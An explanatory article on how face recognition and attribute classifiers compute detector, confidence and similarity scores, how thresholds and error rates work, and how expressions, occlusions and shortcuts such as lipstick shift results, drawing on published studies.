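# How expressions, shadows and props change face classifiers' confidence, and what that means for reported accuracy

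## How a face photograph becomes a score and a decision

Face classifiers are computer programs that identify the person in a photograph, check whether two photographs show the same person, or estimate a face's age, sex or expression. Phones, border gates, police forces and websites with a minimum age all use them. The output depends on the photograph as well as the person, so a grimace, a shadow across one cheek, a hand near the mouth or some drawn stubble can lower a score or change an answer. Woodrow Bledsoe, who started work on computer face recognition in the mid-1960s, said that head position, lighting and facial expression made the problem hard, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). Modern systems cope far better. In searches of 12 million police mugshots, the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry 99.9 percent of the time. However,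 those photographs came mostly from cooperative people in standardised conditions, and accuracy falls sharply without that cooperation and standardisation.

"Facial recognition" has no agreed definition, and people use the term for several tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, distinguishes the main ones. *Verification* compares one photograph with one stored photograph, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. *Identification* compares one photograph with many, as when investigators search a database to name an unknown person. *Attribute estimation*, which the briefing calls facial analysis, estimates a person's age, sex or emotion without identifying them, and an online game might use it to turn away children under 13.

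### From photograph to numbers

Suppose a twelve-year-old girl takes a selfie to join such a game. The picture may have 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, many of which show her room. A *detector* searches the picture for faces and draws a box around each one. Another program finds *landmarks*, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the mouth. The software then shifts, rotates and scales the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit as close as possible to fixed target positions, and crops out the rest. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022), a survey for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, calls this step *alignment* and explains that neural networks can be considerably more accurate when the features appear in roughly the same places in every picture, both in training and in use.

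The resulting crop is small, typically between 112 by 112 and 256 by 256 pixels, according to the National Academies. At 112 by 112, the crop of the girl's face has about a thousandth as many pixels as her original picture. Single hairs and skin pores are lost, but a broad dark area from a shadow or make-up is still visible.

A neural network turns the crop into numbers. Each layer takes weighted combinations of the previous layer's numbers and passes them through a non-linear function. For verification and identification, the network outputs an *embedding* (also called a "template"), a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many varied photographs of each person, so that embeddings of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart, whatever the pose, light or expression. The last layer of an attribute classifier instead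 usually produces one raw score for each possible label.

A face recognition system can fail before it compares any faces. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026), a study of physical disguises, separates detection failure, where the software finds no face or finds one where there is none, from recognition failure, where it misses a known person or returns somebody else. Changes in lighting, partial covering of the face and facial expressions can cause detection failure. When US airport security tried out a touchless identity check, the matching worked well, but the separate algorithm that checked whether a photograph contained a face was right only 88 to 97 percent of the time, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. The agency added a manual capture step, which took two or three seconds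 per passenger.

How well a system finds faces depends heavily on its detector. The hardest part of WIDER FACE, a public benchmark, has many small, badly lit, turned and covered faces. On that part, Merkle and colleagues list an average precision (a score up to 100 that reflects both faces found and false alarms) of 13.7 for the Viola–Jones detector from 2001 and 93.8 for MogFace from 2021. Many publications still use Viola–Jones, so when a study reports that a disguise "defeats face recognition", the disguise may only have stopped an outdated detector from finding the face.

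### Three outputs that people call "confidence"

The *detector score* measures how strongly the contents of the box resemble a face. It does not measure the person's identity or age, and it can be close to its maximum even when the system then fails to recognise the person.

A *confidence score* belongs to a label, such as "female" or "aged 10 to 19". Classifiers usually compute it with the softmax function. If the network gives $K$ labels the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the confidence in label $i$ is

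$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Unless the developer adds a "cannot tell" label, the confidence scores for the age labels therefore add up to 1 even when the face is blurred or half-hidden. If the girl's selfie produces raw scores of 1.0 for "0 to 9", 2.0 for "10 to 19" and 0.0 for "20 to 29", her confidence scores are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Softmax does not guarantee calibration, which would mean that answers given at 0.67 are right two times in three.

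An age check needs a single age. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven age-estimating models. For the vision models that output age classes, it averaged over the classes, weighted by confidence. With midpoints of 5, 15 and 25 years, the girl's estimate is 13.5, so she passes the check for a game with a minimum age of 13. If a change of light raises the raw score for "0 to 9" from 1.0 to 1.3, confidence in "10 to 19" falls from 0.67 to 0.61. That is still the highest of the three, but her estimate drops to 12.8 and she fails the check.

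The *similarity score* compares two embeddings, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. It is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_{i} a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i} a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i} b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Some developers use other measures, and many rescale the result. The National Academies mention scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 2 to 3 and 0 to 19,000, and warn against reading a score on any of them as a probability or a "percentage match".

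In *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells the face-analysis service Rekognition, instead describes the similarity score as "a statistical measure of how likely" two faces are to belong to one person. The National Academies' warning is the safer guide, because the chance that two photographs show the same person depends partly on how often strangers turn up, and neither photograph contains that information. A low score is also ambiguous, since it can come from two different people or from a poor photograph of the right person.

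Rekognition's documentation shows how easy it is to confuse the three outputs. For one sample photograph, AWS lists a "Confidence" of 100 for the face and a separate "Confidence" of 99.6 for the person's gender. AWS's guide *Comparing faces in images* gives a matched face a "Confidence" of 99.99 that the box contains a face, and a "Similarity" of 100. Two of the guide's code samples report that a face "matches with" some percentage "confidence", but the Java sample inserts the similarity score and the Java V2 sample inserts the detector score. Both accept pairs with a similarity of 70 or more, so the V2 sample may report a barely accepted pair as a 99.99 percent match.

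### The decision threshold

The owner of a system turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold, often on the vendor's advice. AWS states that the customer's threshold, not Rekognition itself, determines whether two faces match. The service's default is 80, while several of its code samples use 70. A pair of faces that scores 75 is therefore a match at a threshold of 70 but not at 80.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from many developers. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots false matches against the threshold so that a system's owner can choose a threshold that suits the application's security needs. Identification searches generally have two settings: the number of top matches to return and the threshold a match must reach (Britain's National Physical Laboratory, NPL, 2025). Criminal investigators usually work without a threshold,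 so every search returns a list of candidates, even when the person is not in the database, and a human reviewer has to decide whether any of them match.

In an age check the threshold is an age. Sarridis and colleagues write the rule for an estimate $f(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$ of 13 as

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (old enough)} & \text{if } f(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 \text{ (underage)} & \text{if } f(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

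*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) adds a margin $\delta$ to the threshold $\tau$. Its system classifies a person as above the threshold only if the estimate is at least $\tau + \delta$, and as below it only if the estimate is under $\tau - \delta$. Everyone in between goes to a document check. With a margin of one year, the girl would have been sent to a document check at either estimate, 13.5 or 12.8, so the change of light would have made no difference. The paper uses thresholds of 5, 18 and 60. At the first, a fraudster gains by passing for younger than 5, which avoids the biometric check. At the other two, a fraudster gains by passing for older than the threshold.

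### Measuring the errors

Describing the accuracy of a face recognition algorithm takes at least two percentages, as the NIST computer scientist Patrick Grother explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). A system can wrongly reject a face or wrongly accept one.

Suppose the game also offers login by face, and its owners test it. In 100 attempts by rightful account holders, the software finds no usable face in 4, a *failure to acquire* rate of 4 percent. It rejects 12 of the other 96 same-person comparisons, a *false non-match rate* (FNMR) of 12.5 percent. Rightful users therefore fail in 16 of 100 attempts, but the FNMR leaves out the 4 missing faces unless the testers count them as rejections. In 1,000 comparisons between different people, the software accepts 2, a *false match rate* (FMR) of 0.2 percent. A higher threshold lowers the FMR but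 raises the FNMR, so to compare systems fairly, analysts set each one to the same FMR, such as 1 in 10,000, and report its FNMR at that setting.

For the age check, the owners photograph five children under 13 twice, once in even light and once with a shadow across the face.

| True age | Estimate in even light | Estimate with shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 11 | 12 | 15 |
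| 12 | 15 | 12 |

The *mean absolute error*, the average distance in years between estimate and truth, rises from 1.4 to 2.4. The *true negative rate* (TNR), the share of underage people whom the system correctly classes as underage, falls from four in five to three in five. Of the four children whom the system classes correctly in even light, it gets two wrong in shadow, a *flip rate* of 50 percent. The TNR falls by only 20 points because the system gets the twelve-year-old wrong in even light but right in shadow.

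This also happens with real models. When Sarridis and colleagues drew a moustache on children's photographs, the FairFace model's TNR on one dataset rose only from 83.7 to 84.0 percent, but its flip rate was 4.9 percent.

The ages of the people in the test group matter as much as the choice of measure. A group full of six-year-olds will give a misleadingly high TNR at a limit of 13, since few of their estimated ages will be close to 13. NIST (2026) deals with this in its age-estimation tests by reporting errors for people of one exact age, such as the share of 16-year-olds whose estimated age reaches a given "challenge age". For any such group, the TNR is 1 minus that share.

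### Everyday, improvised and optimised changes

A dark patch on a cheek can come from the shadow of a window frame, a person who chose to stand in the shade, or a projector that casts a computed pattern. The three photographs might look much alike, but they differ in what the person intended and knew about the model.

| Kind of change | Intention | Knowledge of the model | An expression | A shadow |
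|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | No disguise | None needed | A laugh as the camera fires | Sun from one side |
| Improvised | To alter the outcome | Guesswork at most | A deliberate grimace | Standing in shade on purpose |
| Optimised | To push the output in a chosen direction | Access to the model or a similar one | An expression that software selects or edits against the model's score | A light pattern that software computes for the model |

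The goal of a deliberate change can be *dodging*, not being recognised as oneself, or *impersonation*, being recognised as a chosen other person. Petrelli and colleagues use *dodging* more narrowly, to mean passing for some other person, and call matching nobody *evasion*. In an age check, the goal is to move the result across the threshold.

Results for one kind of change do not carry over to another. A failure rate under everyday changes estimates how often ordinary users will have trouble, if the test photographs resemble those in use. A success with an optimised pattern shows how far someone with the right access can move the output, but not how often anyone will. Improvised changes are the hardest to measure because the result depends on what people think to try. Sarridis and colleagues deliberately kept their digital overlays crude to approximate what a child could do with a marker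 or common cosmetics.

A disguise can also be partly improvised and partly optimised. Petrelli and colleagues began with 120 improvised ideas from designers who ignored how the technology works. They then tried 50 of the ideas on a recognition system in the laboratory and based seven finished disguises on the 19 that got past it. They didn't compute a pattern, but they selected ideas by testing them, so the seven disguises should do better than ones chosen without testing.

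## Why a small change to a face can move the score a long way

Trial and error was a reasonable way to choose among the 50 disguise ideas, because the visible size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A little make-up can change a classifier's answer in one case, while a mask over half the face can leave it unchanged in another. This is partly because the formulas for confidence and similarity turn equal changes in a network's output into very unequal changes in the score. The effect also depends on how the change alters the crop and on which features of the face the network uses.

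### Equal losses, unequal scores

When a classifier has only two labels, its confidence in one of them depends on a single number, the gap $g$ between the two raw scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a woman a raw score for "female" that is 4 higher than the one for "male". A shadow or a grimace then reduces that gap. The table compares this photograph with one of another woman, for which the gap starts at 8.

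| Gap before | Loss | Gap after | Confidence in "female" before | Confidence in "female" after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | Right |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.27 | Wrong |
| 4 | 8 | −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Wrong |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | Right |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | Right |

After a loss of 8, the classifier labels the first woman "male" with a confidence of 0.98, the same as its earlier confidence in the right answer. A loss of 5 also makes it misclassify her, but lowers its confidence in the right answer for the other woman by only about 0.05.

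Confidence changes fastest when the gap is near zero. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8. The curve is so flat at large gaps that a very high confidence score doesn't show how large the gap is. Gaps of 6 and 16 both give a confidence that rounds to 1.00, but reducing each by 7 makes the first answer wrong and leaves the second at 1.00.

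With many labels, confidence can fall sharply without any error. For example, a system that chooses among 100 known people might give one of them a raw score of 5 and the other 99 a score of 0. Its confidence in the top name is then 0.60. If the top score drops to 3, confidence falls to 0.17, but the top name is the same and confidence in each of the others is still below 0.01.

Similarity scores have a flat part too. With a threshold of 0.40, two embeddings match if the angle between them is less than about 66 degrees. Increasing the angle from 50 to 70 degrees lowers the similarity from 0.64 to 0.34, so the faces no longer match. Increasing it from 20 to 40 degrees only lowers the similarity from 0.94 to 0.77, which is still well above the threshold.

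Real photographs of one person often start close to such a threshold. Borsukiewicz, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, ran nine recognition models on photographs of 1,000 celebrities. Pairs of photographs of the same woman had an average similarity of 0.46, and pairs of the same man 0.48. Blacking out the 1 percent of pixels that mattered most lowered these averages by 0.12 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.40, both averages would go from a match to a non-match, though 0.40 is only an illustration because the right threshold differs from model to model.

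### Faces that a classifier gets wrong without any change

Some unaltered photographs are already very close to a classifier's decision boundary, or on the wrong side of it. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, using CelebA, a public set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "male", "young" and "wearing lipstick", and the team trained a separate network for each label. When they tested the networks on 1,000 photographs from the training set, 3,790 of the 40,000 answers were wrong.

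For each wrong answer, the team followed the network's gradient to compute a small change to the pixels that might correct it. In 73 percent of cases, a change too faint for a person to notice corrected the answer. The team called these photographs "natural adversarial" images because nobody had tampered with them. One showed a man whom the network had labelled a woman. The same method overturned only 37 percent of the right answers, according to the follow-up, *Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018). Wrong answers therefore tended to lie closer to the network's decision boundary than right ones.

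Many errors that need so small a correction remain after more training. The team compared the finished networks with the same networks after only two passes through the training photographs. At that early stage, 2,918 wrong answers needed only an imperceptible correction. Further training fixed 1,048 of them, but 1,639, or 56 percent, were still wrong and still just as easy to correct, and 1,114 new errors of the same kind had appeared. The average error on the test photographs improved only from 9.8 to 9.2 percent. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that training has this limited effect because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so adjusting a filter to fix one local detail also changes the results everywhere else.

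These networks are old and the corrections were computed, so the experiment did not measure how often a smile or better lighting would have fixed a wrong answer. Some of the "errors" may be differences of opinion, since "attractive" and "big nose" are partly matters of taste. A single network trained on all 40 labels was slightly more accurate than the separate networks but no more stable, and the same method overturned 44 percent of its correct answers.

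Some labels were also much less stable than others. Imperceptible changes could flip the answer for most photographs when the label was "young" or "big nose", but could flip none of the separate networks' answers for "wavy hair" or "wearing necklace".

### When the crop is bad

A visible change to a face can lower the score by making the software crop the face badly, by hiding or deforming useful features, by affecting a small region the model depends on heavily, or by adding or removing a cue the model uses as a shortcut. Several of these can happen at once.

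If the detector finds no face, the system produces no score. If the detector finds the face but misplaces the landmarks, the network receives a crop with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places, and still produces an embedding or a set of confidence scores. You can't tell from the final score that the landmarks were misplaced.

Aligning a face by its landmarks cannot put every feature in its usual place, even when the landmarks are correct. Borsukiewicz and colleagues rotated and shifted photographs of the same person until the landmarks overlapped as well as possible. The eyebrows lined up, but the mouth did not because the expressions differed. The spot at the left edge of the lips in one photograph was on the cheek in another.

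*Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much misplacement lowers accuracy. The researchers divided crops of 112 by 112 pixels into overlapping patches of 28 by 28, trained networks for the different positions, and compared each patch only with the patch at the same position in the other photograph. On a test that pairs frontal with side views, this method was right for 97.0 percent of pairs, compared with 99.3 percent for a network that used the whole face, so its error rate was about four times as high. The researchers then built a network that compares every patch with every patch in the other photograph, and accuracy returned to 99.3 percent.

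They also checked where the best match for each patch lay when both photographs showed the same person. The best match was at the same position for 46 percent of patches in a standard set of news photographs, but for only 20 percent in the frontal-to-side pairs. The improved network also differs from the earlier ones in other ways, so position may not explain the whole gain.

Many published experiments exclude errors in detecting or aligning the face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues discarded the photographs in which their software found no face or more than one, about 3 percent of the total. Rozsa and colleagues used crops aligned using hand-marked landmarks. The error rates in such studies describe only the network, and a complete system will do worse if its detector makes errors.

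### When the change hides or deforms features

Ozturk and colleagues also offer a simple way to see how a covered mouth lowers a similarity score. In their first design, the similarity of two faces is a weighted sum of the similarities of their patches:

$$S(A,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, S_i(A,B)$$

If five patches have equal weights and each has a similarity of 0.6, the total is 0.60. If a scarf brings one patch down to zero, the total is 0.48, still a match at a threshold of 0.40. If it does this to two patches, the total is 0.36 and the match fails. A grimace may hide nothing, but if it stretches two patches so that each drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the total falls to 0.44. In an ordinary network the regions interact, so their contributions don't add up as neatly, but the logic is similar, and the remaining features may or may not be enough for a match.

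Whether the features left visible are enough depends on the margin. Merkle and colleagues report that face masks worsened performance by orders of magnitude in public competitions, even for algorithms trained on masked faces. They add that a border gate will often still accept a traveller in sunglasses or a mask, because current algorithms can reach the required level of security without the hidden features. Both can be true because if the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, failures are a hundred times as common, but 99 travellers in 100 still get through.

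A covered part of a face can lower a match score more than a missing part would. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) maps which pixels raise or lower the similarity of two photographs. When a scarf covered the mouth in one of them, the eyes and forehead raised the similarity, but the mouth region lowered it because the network was comparing a mouth with cloth. A system that could leave the covered region out of the comparison would avoid this penalty.

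### When a small region carries much of the weight

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a survey of 73 people who had used face recognition. Of these, 59 said that a system had at some time failed to recognise them, and 35 said that one had mistaken them for somebody else. The answers cover each person's whole experience, so they do not give an error rate per attempt, and they rely on memory. They do show that such failures are familiar to ordinary users.

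To find out why, the team computed patches that cover 10 percent of a face and lower its similarity to the original photograph as far as possible. A patch that small could be enough to stop a match. This is close to a worst case because the team computed the worst position for one particular model. A hand or scarf of the same size would usually lower the similarity less.

Chen and colleagues then masked the same part of both faces in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Masking the eyes and nose made strangers look much more alike to the model, while masking the mouth or a cheek had less effect. They conclude that a face without its distinctive features resembles an "average" face, which would explain why systems mistake some people for others.

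However, two faces with the same mask also share an identical area, which may account for part of the rise. Ozturk and colleagues found that the similarity between strangers' faces fell sharply when they blurred the regions that had contributed most to it, typically the nose and eyes. These regions strongly influenced similarity in both experiments, but in opposite directions. The direction seems to depend on how the experimenter covers the face.

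Other studies differ on whether the eyes or the nose matter more. In *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021), covering the eyes reduced accuracy much more than covering the mouth, across several methods. Merkle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Grm and colleagues in which covering the whole area around the eyes reduced performance the most, followed by the eyes alone and then, far behind, the nose. But in *VOIDFace* (2025), which describes a recognition system built from separate patches, the nose alone gave the highest accuracy and removing it reduced accuracy the most, while removing either eye usually didn't reduce it at all.

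Facial symmetry probably explains part of the disagreement. If one eye is hidden, the other provides much of the same information, but sunglasses hide both. The nose has no duplicate, and it changes shape less than most of the face. The system's design may also matter, since a network trained on separate patches of the face may weight them differently from one trained on the whole face.

Ozturk and colleagues used seven test sets to measure the accuracy possible from a small region alone. A patch of 56 by 56 pixels in the middle of the crop, a quarter of its area, gave an average accuracy of 94.4 percent, against 95.1 percent for the whole face. The best patch of 28 by 28 pixels, a sixteenth of the area, was just below the centre and gave 89.1 percent. A patch in a bottom corner gave only 59.1 percent, where guessing would give about 50.

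On a test set in which people's beards and moustaches differed between photographs, the central quarter of the face did slightly better than the whole face (94.5 versus 93.7 percent). The rest of the face seems to have been more misleading than informative on that set.

These figures do not prove that an ordinary network ignores three quarters of the face. The team trained a network specially for each region, so the results show how much information a region contains, and a whole-face network may use that information or leave it. For ordinary networks, Borsukiewicz and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ranked pixels by their influence on the similarity score and blacked out the top ones:

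| Share of pixels blacked out | Fall in similarity, most influential pixels | Fall in similarity, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| 5% | 0.264 | 0.102 |
| 10% | 0.337 | 0.167 |

Between 19 and 30 percent of the top 1 percent of pixels were on the nose, depending on the model. Changing the pixels ranked highest for one model lowered the scores of all nine, so much of this pattern is common to the models. Thousands of weaker pixels, each with about a tenth of the influence of the strongest ones, covered most of the face. The ranking also varied from person to person and between photographs of the same person. A small object over the nose or both eyes is therefore likely to lower the score more than one of the same size on a cheek, but no single spot determines the match for everyone.

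### When the model uses a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under different conditions. In one example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes.

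An ordinary test cannot expose such a rule, because developers usually split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental pattern in one is also in the other. In the star and moon pictures, a network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, as moons were smaller than stars. It would have scored equally high with any of the three. Simply collecting more pictures does not solve the problem, according to Geirhos and colleagues, since very large collections contain systematic patterns too.

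CelebA has an obvious pattern of this kind. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.79 between the labels "male" and "wearing lipstick", and −0.67 between "male" and "heavy makeup". (A correlation of −1 would mean the two labels always took opposite values.) Blond hair is also much more common among the women, and Sarridis and colleagues note that gender classifiers trained on CelebA use hair colour as a shortcut.

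Suppose three classifiers each give a woman wearing lipstick a gap of 4 in favour of "female", which corresponds to a confidence of 0.98.

| Gap from her face | Gap from the lipstick | Confidence in "female" with lipstick | Confidence in "female" without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

If nearly all the women in the test set wear lipstick, the three classifiers will have similar accuracy, and the difference between them will go unnoticed until they classify a woman without lipstick. Adding lipstick can change the score as much as removing it. If a man whose face gives a gap of −4 put on lipstick, the last classifier would give him +1 and label him "female". Drawn-on stubble can raise an age estimate in the same way.

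Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy falls as a shortcut gets stronger in *Attention IoU*. They pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and trained networks to name the type of bird. When half of the training birds had the matching background, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 81 percent. When all of them did, it was 21 percent. That network had never seen a land bird on water or a water bird on land, so its training did not require it to separate the bird from the background.

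The same team found that a CelebA classifier for "blond hair" also responded to the eyes, nose and mouth, which contain no hair. This suggests that the link between hair colour and gender works in both directions. Rozsa and colleagues had found signs of similar links in their network for all 40 labels. In one example, a tiny change that switched off "wearing lipstick" also switched off "attractive" and "heavy makeup". When they flipped "young", "attractive" also changed more than half of the time. The separate networks showed much less of this, so training on many labels together appears to strengthen such links.

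### How to tell the causes apart

Different causes can produce the same lower score, but they need different remedies. For example, a better detector will not help a classifier that relies on lipstick. An experimenter with the software and the photographs can check for each cause separately.

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad crop | Inspect the crop, then repeat the run with hand-placed landmarks | The score recovers |
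| Hidden features | Cover the same area of the original photograph with a plain patch | The score falls by about as much |
| Reliance on a small region | Move a patch of fixed size across the face | The score falls steeply at a few positions and little elsewhere |
| Shortcut | Add or remove only the suspected cue in paired photographs | The score moves in the same direction for many people |

None of these checks is perfect. Zhang and Günther point out that a black square has sharp edges, which a network may treat as a feature of some class. Blurring avoids the edges but may not remove the information, since modern networks can still classify heavily blurred pictures well. It is safer to repeat the test with several kinds of covering and trust only the drops in score that occur with all of them. A deformed mouth is even harder to test, because a plain patch removes the mouth, whereas the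 grimace only changed its shape.

Heatmaps that show which parts of a picture influenced the output are quicker, but they can mislead. The popular Grad-CAM method computes a coarse grid of values, often 7 by 7, and stretches it over the picture, assuming that each cell depends on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther showed that this assumption fails in deeper face networks, where cells along the top edge of the grid depended on the middle of the face.

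They compared heatmap methods with *deletion* and *insertion* tests. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes pixels from the photograph, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records how quickly accuracy falls. An insertion test adds the pixels back in the same order. If the heatmap is good, accuracy falls quickly under deletion and recovers quickly under insertion. For photographs of people in scarves, their largest network averaged 69 percent accuracy during deletion with Grad-CAM's ranking and 55 percent with their own. During insertion, it averaged 81 percent with Grad-CAM's ranking and 93 percent with their own.

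Serianni and colleagues got their "blond hair" result with Grad-CAM, so the method may produce some of the apparent response to the eyes and mouth. They also acknowledge that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not whether it uses their colour, shape or texture. Paired photographs give stronger evidence than heatmaps about a suspected shortcut.

Sarridis and colleagues drew make-up or facial hair onto photographs of children, at positions that software calculated from facial landmarks. Each child appeared once unaltered and once with each addition, so differences between children could not explain a change in the estimate.

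In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used image generators to create 26,400 faces from prompts such as "happy" or "unhappy", and ran three gender classifiers on them. The classifiers misclassified women more often than men, especially the women from negative prompts. Because every prompt produced new faces, not pairs showing the same face with different expressions, we can't tell whether expression caused the extra errors. The faces from positive prompts also looked more like the generators' depictions of attractive people, so the classifiers may have responded to age, make-up or the shape of the face instead.

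Even a carefully matched pair of photographs can mix two causes, since a drawn moustache adds a cue and also hides the upper lip. A third version of each photograph, with a skin-coloured patch of the same shape in place of the moustache, would show how much of the change in score comes from covering the lip.

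## What smiles, screams and grimaces do to the score

An expression changes a face in more ways at once than a drawn moustache does. A scream, for example, drops the jaw, stretches the mouth and folds the skin. Researchers measure the combined effect by comparing photographs of the same people with different expressions. Their results range from almost no effect to failure in most attempts, and much of that variation comes from differences between recognition models.

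### What an expression changes in the picture

According to Merkle and colleagues, wrinkles and squinted eyes partly hide features that a neutral face shows clearly, and other facial movements distort them. How much a face changes depends on the emotion. Moderate sadness hardly alters it, while joy pulls at the corners of the mouth.

Biometric Update's *It's disgusting what can fool facial recognition* reports measurements from a Saudi study of people showing six emotions. The positions of the eyes, chin, mouth and forehead changed least. Distances between features changed more, especially from the eyes and ears to the mouth and from the eyes to the eyebrows. Sad faces were most similar to neutral ones, at 93.9 percent, and disgusted faces were least similar, at 92.0 percent. That 1.9-point gap doesn't show whether a system would still recognise the person.

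Opening the mouth wide can push the chin out of the picture that a network receives, as a rough calculation shows. In *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues (2022) used crops of 112 by 112 pixels for three of their networks, with the eyes 36 pixels apart. An adult's pupils are about 63 millimetres apart, so one pixel covers roughly 1.75 millimetres of the face. Opening the mouth by 35 millimetres therefore lowers the bottom lip by about 20 pixels. The mouth is normally about 20 pixels above the lower edge of the crop, so the lip ends up near that edge and the chin falls below it.

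The team aligned frontal faces using only the eyes. Software that also uses the corners of the mouth looks for the best overall fit to all these points, so a wide-open mouth can shift or shrink the whole face in the crop.

Smiles, screams and grimaces matter to a recognition system because the stored photograph usually shows a neutral face. Border control systems require neutral expressions, and the international standard for face image quality lists a neutral expression and a closed mouth among the properties to check, as *FaceOracle* (2025) notes. If the camera photographs someone laughing or shouting, the network has to match that image to a neutral one.

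### Six emotions and three networks

*Facial Expressions as a Vulnerability in Face Recognition* (Peña, Morales and colleagues, 2020) measured this mismatch on CFEE, a set of laboratory photographs of 230 people. Everyone faced the camera in even light with nothing covering the face and posed each expression once, so expression was almost the only difference between two photographs of the same person. The team used the neutral face and six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and fear.

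The study tested three face recognition networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 were both trained on the VGGFace2 photo collection and used the MTCNN face detector. LResNet100E-IR, the strongest of the three, was trained on MS-Celeb-1M and used the RetinaFace detector.

The scores in this experiment are distances between embeddings, so a higher number means that two photographs are less alike. If both embeddings have length 1, as is usual, a distance $d$ corresponds to a cosine similarity of

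$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

Distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 then correspond to similarities of about 0.88, 0.76 and 0.50.

The team also tested identification by checking whether a query photograph of a person was closer to another photograph of that person than to any photograph of someone else. The other people came from CFEE, a second laboratory set called CK+ and the celebrity collection CelebA, with about 31,000 photographs in total. The table gives the average distance between a person's neutral and emotional photographs. The percentage in brackets is how often the emotional photograph was the closest match to the neutral query.

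| Expression | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | LResNet100E-IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.77 (96.0%) | 0.50 (100%) | 0.55 (100%) |
| Sad | 0.73 (90.3%) | 0.52 (100%) | 0.53 (100%) |
| Surprised | 0.73 (89.4%) | 0.50 (100%) | 0.51 (99.7%) |
| Fearful | 0.78 (84.2%) | 0.55 (98.8%) | 0.56 (100%) |
| Angry | 0.86 (77.3%) | 0.61 (97.1%) | 0.59 (100%) |
| Disgusted | 0.96 (50.3%) | 0.67 (94.4%) | 0.65 (99.3%) |

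Every network was least accurate on disgusted faces, followed by angry and fearful ones. VGG16 was correct on 50.3 percent of disgusted faces, ResNet-50 on 94.4 percent and LResNet100E-IR on 99.3 percent. VGG16 and ResNet-50 shared their training photographs and detector, so the difference between them must come mostly from the network itself. LResNet100E-IR used a new training collection and a new detector, so its further gain could also come from either of those.

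The failure rate depends on more than the average distance from neutral. For VGG16, happy faces were slightly further from neutral than sad ones, yet the network found them more often. Peña and colleagues observed that the distances for happy faces cluster more tightly around their average. This probably explains the difference, because failures come from the people whose faces change most, and a tighter cluster includes fewer of them.

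In a search with a surveillance camera, the query photograph usually shows an emotional face and the database photograph a neutral one. When the query was a disgusted face, VGG16 ranked the same person's neutral photograph first 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.3 percent for ResNet-50 and 99.7 percent for LResNet100E-IR. Swapping the query and database photographs can change the ranking even though the distance between them stays the same, because different strangers most resemble the disgusted face and the neutral one.

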